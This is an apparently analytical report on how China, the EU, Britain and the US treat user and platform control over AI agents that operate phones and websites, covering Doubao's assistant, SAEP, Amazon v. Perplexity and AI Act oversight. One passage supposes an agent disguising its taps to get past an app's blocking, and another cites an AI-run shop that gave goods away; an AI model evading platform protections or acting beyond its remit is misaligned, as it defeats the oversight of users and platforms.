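ByteDance's Doubao assistant first appeared on the Nubia M153, a phone that ZTE launched on 1 December 2025 for developers and industry professionals. *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* (Li, Lv and Zheng, 2025) reports that within days, users who tried to run WeChat through the assistant saw a warning about their "login environment", and WeChat logged them out. The Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank apps displayed instructions to disable the assistant before continuing. WeChat said it had taken no deliberate action and that its security controls might have reacted to the phone.

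The phone granted the assistant an Android permission that those controls could react to. The permission, INJECT_EVENTS, lets software produce taps and swipes as if they came from a finger, and phone makers normally keep it for their own system components. The Doubao team replied that the assistant used it only with the user's explicit consent, did not make payments or verify identity for the user, and did not store screen content in the cloud. This reply may have reassured users, but it didn't help a bank distinguish the assistant from malware that also simulates taps.

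On the day of the launch, an industry standards committee published guidelines on agent security. Under these guidelines, Li and colleagues report, agents must not bypass an app's verification measures by simulating the user's behaviour. The committee also acknowledged in the guidelines that a robust system of dual authorisation will take time to build.

### Reading the screen or using an interface

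An agent that works through screenshots and simulated taps, as Doubao does, can operate almost any app without the developer changing anything. 上观新闻's *150多款App拒绝“豆包手机”，智能体争夺超级应用，从抢流量转向谈合作* (2026) describes the drawbacks. The agent can see whatever is on the screen, including payment passwords, chats and photos of identity documents. Its taps can set off fraud controls, and the constant screenshots use a lot of power and computation.

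With an official interface, the app's developer instead publishes a list of functions that an agent can call. For example, a flight search function could take a date and two cities and return fares. Many developers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for such lists from the American company Anthropic. The agent never has to look at the page, each call can be traced, and a redesign of the app doesn't break anything. Another protocol, A2A, lets the user's agent hand the whole task to an agent run by the service.

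Interfaces spread slowly because each app has to build one and agree on terms. The Chinese company StepFun largely avoided screen control on the agent phone it put on sale in October 2026. More than 100 apps connected to the phone, and the travel company Ctrip opened its flight, hotel and train searches. Taobao, WeChat and Douyin were not among the first partners.

When an app offers an interface for agents, its developer consents to their use of the app by choosing which functions they can call. An interface should also make the user's veto more reliable. A phone can require approval for any call to a function named "pay", whereas an agent that taps on a screen first has to recognise that a particular button will charge the card. The argument over dual authorisation is therefore mostly about agents that operate apps through the screen.

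### Should the user's permission be enough?

The platforms' best argument is about security. CCTV News's *AI手机一句话办事 为何被各大应用说“不”？* (2026) points out that nobody has settled who is responsible if an authorised agent picks up a virus or leaks private data. An app company could face complaints about a transfer made by software it neither chose nor tested. The screen also shows information that isn't only the user's. A WeChat user can let an agent read their messages, but the friends who sent those messages haven't agreed.

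Chinese courts developed dual authorisation in unfair-competition cases. Under this rule, an app that obtains a platform's data through a user's login must first get the platform's permission. In the best-known case, which ended in 2016, Weibo sued the networking app Maimai, which had collected the Weibo profile details of people who did not use Maimai. The court held that Maimai needed Weibo's permission as well as the users'.

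*AI智能体的数据授权谁说了算* ("Who decides on data authorisation for AI agents?", 2026), by an associate professor of law at Wuhan University, argues against extending this rule to agents. It argues that the courts were correcting harm between particular competitors by interpreting a general clause, at a time when China had few data statutes. Later laws, including the Personal Information Protection Law, require consent from the person the data is about, not the company that stores it. The article also argues that users booking a flight need nobody's permission to tap the search button, so it would be strange if the same tap became unlawful because they had asked an agent to do it.

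The platforms reasonably answer that an agent's tap isn't quite the same as a person's. An agent searching for a flight could keep a copy of every screen or repeat the search a thousand times an hour, which a person wouldn't do. The article partly agrees, conceding that agents could use the user's permission as a pretext for gathering excessive data and that large-scale automation could disrupt a platform's fraud controls. It would limit each permission to what the task needs, so an agent buying a train ticket couldn't look through chats or photo albums.

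Both sides can find support in the 2025 revision of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law. The new Article 13(3) forbids a business to use improper means, such as fraud, coercion, or evading or breaking technical protections, to obtain or use data that another business lawfully holds. The Wuhan article reads this as a test of conduct that replaces the need for prior permission. But if WeChat detects an agent and logs it out, an agent that disguises its taps to get back in is arguably evading a technical protection. On that reading, a platform can still veto an agent by blocking it first. The Wuhan article responds that platforms may stop abnormal logins and floods of requests but shouldn't block a visitor merely for being a machine.

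Competition is the strongest argument against the veto. If every app can refuse, a new agent depends on permission from companies that would rather users chose their own agents. 上观新闻 found that many platforms object to losing visitors to a new entry point and being left with small service fees, not to AI access as such. 宁 reports that two lawyers at the Fudan seminar went further, saying that security is often just the public reason for a commercial decision. However, the security risk can be real even when a company also has a commercial motive.

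Participants in the seminar roughly agreed that platforms shouldn't demand a second authorisation for everyday errands, but that an extra safeguard makes sense for payments and other sensitive steps. This approach is more convincing than a veto over whole apps, since an airline can protect its payment page without blocking a fare search. It works less well for messaging apps, where almost every page contains other people's words.

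Existing law offers users little help in the meantime. Zhai Wei, the legal scholar who described agents as tools, suggested that a dominant platform that refuses agents without good reason might be abusing its position or breaking the ban on "malicious incompatibility". The lawyer Jiang Guoqiang noted that dominance is relatively hard to prove in China. Any such case would also come too late to help the user buy the ticket.

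### What if a developer doesn't answer?

The second Doubao phone, the Nubia NaviX Ultra, went on sale on 14 September 2026 with a proposed solution, the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP). It lets developers refuse screen control for a whole app, particular pages or particular purposes. Huxiu describes seven options, including banning screenshots and simulated input, and stopping the agent from publishing posts, deleting content or claiming rewards.

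During a 30-day notice period, the assistant operated only the phone's system apps, ByteDance's own apps and apps whose developers had agreed. After that, it would start operating apps whose developers hadn't refused, in stages according to risk. Developers can still refuse later.

By the end of the period, 155 apps had refused to let the assistant operate them (杨, 2026, *155款APP拒绝豆包助手AI自动化操作，腾讯、阿里、美团、快手在列*). 上观新闻 counts 65 from Tencent alone. 金融界's *150余款应用拒绝向豆包手机助手开放屏幕自动化操作权限，努比亚称智能体能力会持续进化* (2026) also names Taobao, Alipay, the ride-hailing service Didi, two large banks, all three big telecoms operators, and the AI companies DeepSeek and Kimi. People can still use these apps by hand. But on the Shanghai trip, the assistant couldn't order a Didi to the airport or check the route in Alibaba's map app, Amap, whatever the user had authorised.

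These refusals cover whole apps, even though SAEP also offers partial ones. A map developer worried about privacy could have hidden the user's saved addresses and still allowed route searches. This suggests security wasn't the only concern, although a developer might also doubt that another company's software would comply with a partial refusal.

CCTV News compares SAEP to the "robots" protocol, which websites use to declare what search engines may copy. Zheng Senwen, an engineer at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the broadcaster that a standard declaration moves conflicts to an earlier stage and makes it easier to negotiate with millions of apps. Under both protocols, anyone who declares nothing has effectively agreed. That default is easier to accept for public web pages than for an account with the user's money in it. Huxiu also doubts that it would be legally valid. Under Article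 140 of China's Civil Code, silence counts as consent only if the law provides for it, the parties agreed to it, or it fits their trading practice.

Three weeks after the notice period ended, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology chose the opposite default in its notice on devices with preinstalled agents. App stores should get developers to declare, by electronic signature, whether agents may call their apps, 人民网 reports. An agent may not force a call to an app whose developer hasn't declared consent. A developer that ignored the SAEP announcement hasn't signed a declaration, so it seems Doubao would have to stay out of its app.

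The wording could be read more narrowly. "Force" (强制) might cover only an agent that overrides a refusal or a technical block, in which case Doubao could continue to operate apps whose developers haven't replied. "Call" (调用) might mean only the use of an official interface, but that would make the rule nearly pointless, since developers who build an interface have already agreed. A phone maker that needs the ministry's licence would be safer waiting for the developer to sign.

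As reported, the declaration is also less detailed than SAEP, because it covers only whether agents may call the app, not which functions they may use. A developer who wants to allow fare searches but not orders would still need something like SAEP.

### What each company keeps for the user

Huxiu compares Alipay's Abao, WeChat's Xiaowei and the second Doubao phone, which differ greatly in how they treat developers and users. Abao and Xiaowei mostly operate mini-programs, small apps that run inside Alipay or WeChat, while Doubao can in principle operate anything on the phone.

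| | Abao | Xiaowei | Doubao |
|---|---|---|---|
| What if a developer does nothing? | Abao can operate the mini-program by reading its screen | Xiaowei stays out | The assistant stays out for 30 days, after which SAEP allows gradual access |
| What does the user permit at the start? | All mini-program services, by switching to the AI version | Nothing across services until the user turns it on | Phone operation, by turning it on |
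| Who pays? | Abao, after separate confirmation | The user, with a password or biometric check | The user, according to the team's statement in December 2025 |

Abao puts the user's instruction ahead of the merchant's consent. If a shop hasn't built an interface, Abao reads and taps through its pages unless the shop opts out. Alipay nevertheless refuses to let Doubao operate the Alipay app in the same way. Alipay could fairly argue that the cases differ because it hosts the mini-programs and has agreements with the merchants, but has no such relationship with Doubao. Still, a shop that never agreed to screen reading might not see much difference between the two cases.

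WeChat asks developers first. They can let WeChat work out a mini-program's functions from its existing pages, or they can package the functions themselves. The user then grants access, but WeChat rules out some actions altogether. Its agent, Xiaowei, will draft a post for Moments, WeChat's social feed, but won't publish it or send mass messages. Huxiu describes these limits as a product decision rather than a technical constraint, and says they help WeChat avoid legal disputes over whether the agent's words were really the user's.

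In the terms of China's May 2026 policy, publishing a post on WeChat is now a reserved decision, although no regulator has said so. The companies also classify payment differently. It is an authorised decision for Abao but effectively a reserved one for Xiaowei and Doubao. A user who changes phones or apps could therefore get an agent with more power than the last one, without any change in the law.

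Third-party developers add their own reserved decisions through SAEP. If a photo app forbids agents to delete content, only the user can delete a photo there, even if they would rather delegate the job. This may protect the user from a serious mistake, but it limits the user's choice as well as the agent's, and the user can't change it in any settings page.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The American dispute concerned Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity with a built-in agent called the Assistant. A customer logs into their Amazon account and asks the Assistant to find or buy something. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the page. The customer's own browser then sends the requests to Amazon.

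Amazon had told Perplexity that it did not permit this, and Perplexity had declined to label the Assistant in a way that would let Amazon identify and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a US district court granted a preliminary injunction, in effect requiring dual authorisation. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the judge applied an earlier ruling against a company called Power Ventures, under which a platform can revoke a third party's access even if the user consents.

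On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court held that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person", so the person who accessed Amazon was the customer (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). The court distinguished the Power Ventures case partly because Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The judges added that criminal statutes should be read narrowly, and that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to prosecution. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

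The ruling supports the argument that the agent's act is the user's own, but only for one statute and one agent design. The court wrote that it did "not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The result might differ for OpenAI's Dots, because each works from its own cloud computer and a shop might well be dealing directly with the developer's servers. The ruling is also preliminary, and Amazon's claims continue in the district court.

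The court also did not require Amazon to admit agents. A footnote preserves Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms of service, and nothing in the decision stops it from trying to detect and block them. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* reports that those terms bind customers who "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent". If the agent's act is treated as the user's, the user may also be the one who breaches the contract. ComplexDiscovery's *Ninth Circuit vacates Amazon injunction; AI agent logs emerge as eDiscovery issue* cites the journalist Mike Masnick's warning that platforms could now pursue users with demand letters and civil claims.

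### The Commission's order on WhatsApp

The European case began in October 2025, when Meta changed its terms to ban third-party general-purpose AI assistants from WhatsApp's business interface. Meta later let them back in for a fee. According to the Wuhan article, the European Commission considered that the fee had the same effect as the ban and that Meta might be abusing a dominant position. In June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore access on the earlier terms.

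The order is an interim measure, which EU competition law allows when there appears to be an infringement and waiting for a final decision could seriously and irreparably damage competition. At the Fudan seminar, the lawyer Mei Zhen discussed the order alongside the Digital Markets Act, which requires certain large platforms to open some functions to rivals. The Wuhan article's account instead relies on the rule against abuse of dominance, which is more general and requires proof of a company's market power.

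The Wuhan article cites the order as evidence that the user's choice should come first, but the case concerned an outside assistant that people messaged inside WhatsApp through its business interface, as they would message a shop. The assistant did not take over their accounts, read their other conversations or send messages in their name. The order therefore protects a user's choice of assistant but does not decide whether WhatsApp must let an agent operate the app.

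The seminar discussion produced a principle that could cover both situations. If a platform's own agent can perform an automated action, the platform shouldn't refuse the same action to an outside agent without good reason. Under that principle, WeChat would have trouble keeping Doubao out of a travel mini-program that Xiaowei can search. WeChat could still stop Doubao from posting to Moments, because it doesn't let Xiaowei do that either.

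## What rights do people have under European Union and British law?

Neither the European Union nor Britain gives people a general right to approve or veto what their own AI agent does. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act) requires that people can interrupt and override AI systems it classes as high-risk, but it gives that power to overseers whom an organisation appoints. Data protection law restricts certain automated decisions about a person, but these will rarely include an agent's choice of flight. A traveller in the EU or Britain who asks an agent to book the Shanghai trip therefore depends mostly on the controls the developer chose to build.

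### Who can stop a system under the AI Act?

Article 14 of the Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu (*Article 14*), requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems while they are in use. A system must allow its overseers to understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output and stay alert to their own tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output, and to stop the system in a safe state.

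Article 14 of the EU's AI Act doesn't generally require a system to get approval before it acts, even when it spends a person's money. The one exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. A deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although police and border authorities can be exempt.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A private traveller who uses an agent to book a trip is not a deployer, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use. The Act therefore doesn't require anyone to appoint an overseer for the booking, and it doesn't give the traveller that role.

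The rules differ for business travel, but they don't necessarily give the traveller more power. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that employees who follow their employer's instructions are not separate deployers. If a company's booking agent were high-risk, the company could make its travel manager the overseer, and the employee taking the trip would have no power under Article 14. A freelancer booking a trip to see a client probably is a deployer, since the guidelines treat any activity that regularly earns money as professional.

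Human oversight under Article 14 is also of limited use to consumers because it aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which do not include an inconvenient departure time. The approval request that European travellers often see when they pay online comes from the separate authentication rules in payment law.

| Provision | What it provides | Who benefits from it | Applies from |
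|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | The ability to monitor, override and stop a high-risk system | Overseers assigned by the deployer | 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Article 26 | Competent overseers, and notice to people about whom a listed system makes or helps make decisions | The deployer chooses the overseers; the people affected receive the notice | The same dates |
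| Article 50(1) | Notice that one is dealing with AI | Anyone who interacts directly with the system, including its user | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 86 | An explanation of a decision | A person affected by a deployer's decision | 2 August 2026, though probably with little effect before December 2027 |

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules to these later dates because technical standards and national assessment systems were late. As of December 2026, no company has to comply with Article 14 or 26. Even after the new dates, a system already on the market will generally be exempt until its design changes significantly. That exemption may not last long for consumer agents, because developers update them frequently.

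### Could a general agent count as high-risk?

A system is high-risk if it needs outside assessment and is either a regulated product or a safety component of one. It is also high-risk if its intended use falls within one of eight areas in Annex III, which include employment, education, credit and migration. Booking a holiday isn't on the list, but an agent that books holidays can often do other tasks, such as sorting job applications for a small business.

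In May 2026 the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) proposed treating high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider (usually the developer) presents the system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. This would apply particularly where the uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the advertising promotes them. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that human involvement doesn't remove high-risk status under the draft, so a developer couldn't avoid the rules just by adding approval requests.

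If the Commission keeps this approach, the developer of a general agent will have to either exclude high-risk uses throughout its materials or build the product to meet Article 14. Building to meet Article 14 could help the Shanghai traveller indirectly, because a stop button built for an employer's overseer may also appear in the consumer version. The traveller still wouldn't have a right to that button, since the developer's duty is to design for overseers whom a deployer appoints.

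### Do the oversight duties suit agents?

Even where Article 14 applies, it may require a kind of control that people can't have over an agent. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that agents can act too quickly and at too large a scale for an overseer to follow, especially when they pass work to other agents. Overseers also have only a limited understanding of how an agent reaches its decisions, so it is hard for them to know when to step in.

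Their objections to stopping and reversing an agent are more specific. Somebody must specify in advance what should trigger an emergency kill-switch, which is difficult when an agent works in unfamiliar situations. A rollback needs a safe state to return to, and none exists once a booking site has the traveller's ID number.

The paper opens with an Anthropic experiment in which the company's Claude model ran a small vending business. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. The paper emphasizes that Claude's problems in the first trial appeared throughout its operation and not in a single bad output. A user who can veto only individual steps could miss such problems, because a discount may look reasonable by itself even if it is the twentieth that day.

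Gardhouse and colleagues also identify a gap between Articles 14 and 26. A provider must build in oversight measures or specify measures for the deployer to adopt, but in their reading the deployer isn't clearly required to adopt them. The deployer must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and suspend it when certain risks arise. Their reading seems too pessimistic for simple measures. If the instructions tell a company to have a person approve every rejection of a job applicant, and the company skips that step, it has not followed the instructions. The gap is more plausible for elaborate monitoring that the instructions describe only in general terms. The Commission may settle the point in the guidance on Articles 14 and 26 that the 2026 amendments require it to issue.

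The European Commission says in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that the Act's existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are sufficient, so the rules for both already apply to agents. It adds that the Act's ban on harmful manipulation may require safeguards in an agent's design, but calls its thinking on agents preliminary. The Digital Omnibus also suggests that the Act covers agents, because it lists "Agentic AI" among the technologies that outside assessors can apply to examine. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Panai, Feliciano and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats agents as systems that the Act regulates according to risk, and notes that providers are also subject to data protection and cybersecurity law.

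None of this really answers the critique by Gardhouse and colleagues, who accept that most agents are AI systems under the Act but complain that its duties don't work well for agents. Hacker and Holweg offer a better answer in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*. They want oversight to shift towards the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates agents and their tools. A check in that layer could hold every payment above a limit, whichever agent requested it, and run as fast as the agents do. A person would still have to choose the limit and deal with the held payments.

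Article 14 requires oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, and gives overseers their powers "as appropriate and proportionate". A regulator could reasonably conclude from this wording that the power to override an irreversible action is of little use unless the system pauses before taking it. The critique therefore applies most strongly to relying on a stop button or a rollback alone, and less to limits that people set before the agent starts, although somebody has to anticipate which actions need limits.

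### What must an agent disclose?

Article 50(1) is more useful to consumers because it applies whether or not the system is high-risk and no matter who deploys it. Providers must design AI systems so that people who interact with them directly know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A provider that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, with lower ceilings for smaller companies.

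The transparency guidelines say that an agent should disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. If the traveller's agent emails a hotel in Shanghai to ask for a late check-in, it should tell the receptionist both facts. Providers often can't predict whom an agent will contact, so they should build it to identify itself whenever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person. The rule doesn't cover calls between machines if their output isn't meant to reach anyone, so an agent that orders a ticket through an airline's software interface may not have to disclose anything.

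Agents should also identify themselves to the person instructing them at every new interaction and at key steps, such as authorisation, reporting and validation. The European Commission includes cases where the agent relies on output from other agents. This is the closest the AI Act comes to the "right to know" in China's Opinions, but it covers much less. The agent must tell the traveller that an AI is asking for authorisation, which they presumably knew, but need not tell them that it rejected a later flight to save 200 yuan. The guidelines also assume an authorisation step without requiring one.

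These guidelines aren't binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, and it might not accept everything in them. Article 50(1) itself requires notice that a person is interacting with AI, but doesn't mention whom the AI represents. A duty to name the user could also be unwelcome to someone who wants an agent to ask hotels for prices anonymously.

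Article 86 gives a different group of people a right to an explanation. As reproduced in Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), it covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from most of the high-risk systems in Annex III. If such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the deployer to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

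A rejected loan applicant could use the right in Article 86, but a traveller whose own agent picked a poor flight could not. The 2026 postponement did not cover Article 86, so the right appears to have applied since August. However, it depends on a high-risk classification that doesn't apply until December 2027, so it probably has little effect until then. It also doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right, as data protection law often does.

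### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to health data and other sensitive information.

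The Court of Justice interpreted Article 22 broadly in *SCHUFA* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a credit score for a woman, and a bank then refused her a loan. The agency argued that it only produced a number and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the bank might be unable to explain the score, while the agency that could explain it would owe the applicant nothing under Article 22. The Court also read the article as a general prohibition on such decisions that applies even if the person never objects.

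Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that people must be told, in a form they can understand, what procedure and principles were actually applied to their data. A complex formula isn't enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might help. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides what to disclose.

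### Does Article 22 cover a person's own agent?

Read literally, Article 22 could cover an agent that orders and pays for a flight without asking. The agent uses personal data to make a choice, and the order binds the traveller to a contract, which is a legal effect. The GDPR exempts the traveller's private use but not the company that provides the agent, so that company would usually be answerable for at least some of the processing.

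This reading faces two objections. Article 22 protects people from decisions that others make about them, but an agent's act may legally be the user's own, as some Chinese lawyers at the Fudan seminar argued. And once the agent pauses for approval, the decision may no longer be solely automated.

*SCHUFA* complicates that last point, because a traveller who approves every proposal draws strongly on the agent's choice, much as the bank did on the credit score. The comparison isn't very convincing, though, because the Court was protecting an applicant from a legal gap between two companies, while here the person relying on the output is also the one who needs protection. It would be stronger if a developer designed the approval page so that users couldn't see what they were agreeing to.

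Even if Article 22 applies, it gives the traveller little protection. The developer could probably rely on the traveller's explicit consent, or argue that automated choices are necessary for a contract whose purpose is to delegate them. The traveller could then demand human intervention, but the person intervening would be an employee of the developer, who knows less about the traveller's preferences than the traveller does.

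The explanation required by *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* would be more helpful. A traveller might learn that the agent chose the six o'clock flight because their calendar showed several early starts, and could then correct the agent if it had misread their preferences. Because the explanation comes after the booking, the traveller can use it to improve later decisions but not to veto the first one.

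Article 22 protects the traveller much better when someone else's system makes the decision. If an AI agent working for a landlord rejects the traveller's application for a flat without meaningful human involvement, the traveller can contest the refusal. Article 22 might also apply if a fraud system blocks their card and the consequences are serious enough. Article 24 of China's data law also depends heavily on how significant the effect is.

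Other GDPR rights don't have this condition. If the agent relies on the traveller's consent to read their calendar, they can withdraw it at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. They can also ask for a copy of their data, which may include parts of the activity log. As in China, users therefore have firmer control over the agent's access to their data than over its purchases.

Ordinary consumer law also lets people undo some of an agent's purchases. In both the EU and Britain, people who buy goods online can usually cancel within 14 days without giving a reason, so a shopper whose agent ordered unwanted shoes can return them. Since June 2026, the EU has required online sellers to provide a withdrawal button where that right exists. The right doesn't cover flights or hotel rooms for fixed dates, which are the most expensive parts of the Shanghai trip.

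### Britain

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its rule on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. The old rule prohibited significant automated decisions unless an exception applied. Organisations may now generally make such decisions if they have a lawful basis for using the data and provide safeguards. They must tell the person about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. The tighter restrictions still apply when a decision relies on sensitive data. An agent that chose flights partly because the traveller uses a wheelchair might therefore need explicit consent.

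The new articles define a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", but don't specify whose involvement counts. A user who compares three flights and picks one is surely meaningfully involved, but one who just taps "approve" on a total price may not be. Ministers can clarify the phrase by regulation, and it would be useful if they covered user approval. Until then, developers have some reason to show users enough detail to make a real choice, although the legal benefit is modest because the law now allows most automated decisions anyway.

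In its January 2026 report *Tech Futures: Agentic AI*, the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, emphasised that organisations remain responsible for how the agents they develop or use handle personal data. It warned that developers might allow for open-ended tasks by defining an agent's purposes too broadly, and that agents might use more data than they need. For example, "help with trips" could justify reading years of emails, whereas "find a flight next week" justifies reading a few days of the calendar. A narrow purpose therefore limits what the agent can do without going back to the user.

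The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, published guidance in March 2026 for businesses that use agents to deal with customers. Under the guidance, a business is as responsible for its agent's conduct as for an employee's, even if another company supplied the agent. The authority can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law. The guidance mainly protects people who deal with a shop's agent, but consumer law also applies to companies that sell agents to consumers. If such a company advertised that users approve every purchase and its agent then bought things without asking, the advertisement could be misleading. British consumers may therefore have a stronger complaint if a company promised them control and failed to provide it than if it never promised any.

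On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and proposed a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The main concern was AI that improves itself without human direction, but the compact would also cover human oversight and the disclosure of incidents. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. The announcement gave users no new power over their agents, and Burnham didn't say whether "human control" means control by the user, the developer or the state.

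## How do the United States, Singapore and South Korea draw the line?

Singapore gives the most direct guidance on which actions an agent should refer to a person, a question that China's policy leaves open. Singapore's framework lists payments, permanent deletions and outgoing messages, among others, but companies don't have to follow it. Binding law in the United States and South Korea mostly deals with other matters. American contract law generally treats an agent's purchase as the user's own, and new rules in California and Colorado protect people from decisions that businesses make about them. South Korea requires companies to tell users that a service runs on AI. None of these binding rules would require an agent to ask the user before buying the ticket to Shanghai.

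### Contracts that no person reviewed

If an American traveller's agent books a flight, the contract probably binds the traveller, even if they never looked at it. This rule comes mainly from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model state law that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws approved in 1999. The law firm Proskauer notes that every state except New York has adopted it.

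UETA defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start or respond to a transaction without a person's review. The drafters mostly had simple software in mind, such as a carmaker's computer that orders parts within preset limits. But they also foresaw something closer to today's products, writing in their official comments that AI might produce agents able "to act autonomously, and not just automatically", and that courts could interpret the definition accordingly.

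Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the terms. An electronic agent and a person can also form one. According to the comments, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, which includes the acts of their electronic agent. The comments describe such an agent as a tool with no will of its own, much as the Ninth Circuit described Perplexity's assistant in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. The federal E-SIGN Act also recognises contracts made by electronic agents, provided the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

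Section 14 can help a user whose agent finds a bargain. If an airline's pricing software offers a cheap fare and the agent accepts it, the airline can't escape the contract because no employee approved the price. But the section works against a user whose agent chose badly, because the user can't escape the contract by arguing that they never saw the terms. It gives less guidance on an agent that spends 7,000 yuan on a 5,000-yuan budget, since the drafters' example is a computer that stays within its limits.

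### When can a user undo the mistake?

Section 10 of UETA lets individuals undo some electronic mistakes, but it rarely helps when their own agent made the mistake. It applies when a person makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, and that agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. The person must promptly notify the other party, return or destroy what they received, and not have benefited from it. A seller can't remove this right in its terms and conditions.

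Suppose the traveller types "12" instead of "2" for the number of passengers, and the airline's booking bot charges the card without showing a confirmation page. The traveller can cancel the extra tickets if they act promptly. This right doesn't apply if the traveller's own agent enters "12". The commissioners explain that it covers only human error, and that other rules apply to a mistake by an electronic agent, which they call a "system error".

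The outcome is less clear when the traveller gives their own agent the wrong date and the agent books it. The error is human, but the traveller made it while instructing their own software. They could argue that they were dealing with the airline's system through a tool, as they would through a browser. This argument is stronger if the agent only filled in a form as instructed than if it also picked the flight. In most cases, a confirmation page on the airline's site would defeat the claim anyway. The drafters wanted to encourage such pages, but they pictured a person reading them, and an agent can click through one in a fraction of a second.

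A user whose agent erred has two other options. The first applies if the user and the seller agreed on a security procedure for detecting errors, such as a callback or an acknowledgment. If one side follows the procedure and the other doesn't, and the procedure would have caught the error, the side that followed it can avoid the erroneous record. The rule covers machine errors too. For example, if a shop agreed to send every large order to the user's phone for confirmation but skipped that step, the user might be able to cancel an order that their agent had garbled. But few consumers have such an agreement with a shop. The rule also concerns errors in what one party transmits to the other, so it wouldn't cover an inconvenient flight that the agent ordered accurately.

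The second option is the general law of mistake. Courts may release a party from a contract if the other side had reason to know of the mistake, or if enforcing it would be unconscionable. An airline that receives an order for 200 seats from one holidaymaker has reason to suspect an error, but an order for one seat on a 6 a.m. flight looks normal. A court might also decide that a user who delegates a choice accepts the risk of a poor one. Separate federal rules on unauthorised transfers determine whether the user can recover the money from their bank.

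### California's opt-out

California's rules on automated decision-making technology come closer to giving people a veto, but over a different kind of decision. They apply when a business uses the technology to make a "significant decision" about a consumer, one that provides or denies lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare. The rules took effect at the start of 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the requirements for these decisions, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

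The business must notify people before it uses the technology and explain the purpose and their rights. People can then opt out, with some exceptions. For example, a business need not offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. People can also ask how the technology worked and how the business used its output in their case.

A loan applicant could use the opt-out to keep a model from deciding their application on its own. The traveller couldn't use it to keep their own agent from choosing a flight, because that isn't a significant decision under the rules. Even an agent that searches for flats would probably fall outside the rules. It might discard a listing the user would have liked, but the landlord provides or denies the housing.

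A business can avoid the rules entirely by involving a person in the decision. According to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, this person must know how to interpret the technology's output, analyse it alongside other information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. An employer therefore can't avoid the rules by having a recruiter click through a list of automatic rejections, although a rejected applicant may find it hard to learn whether this happened.

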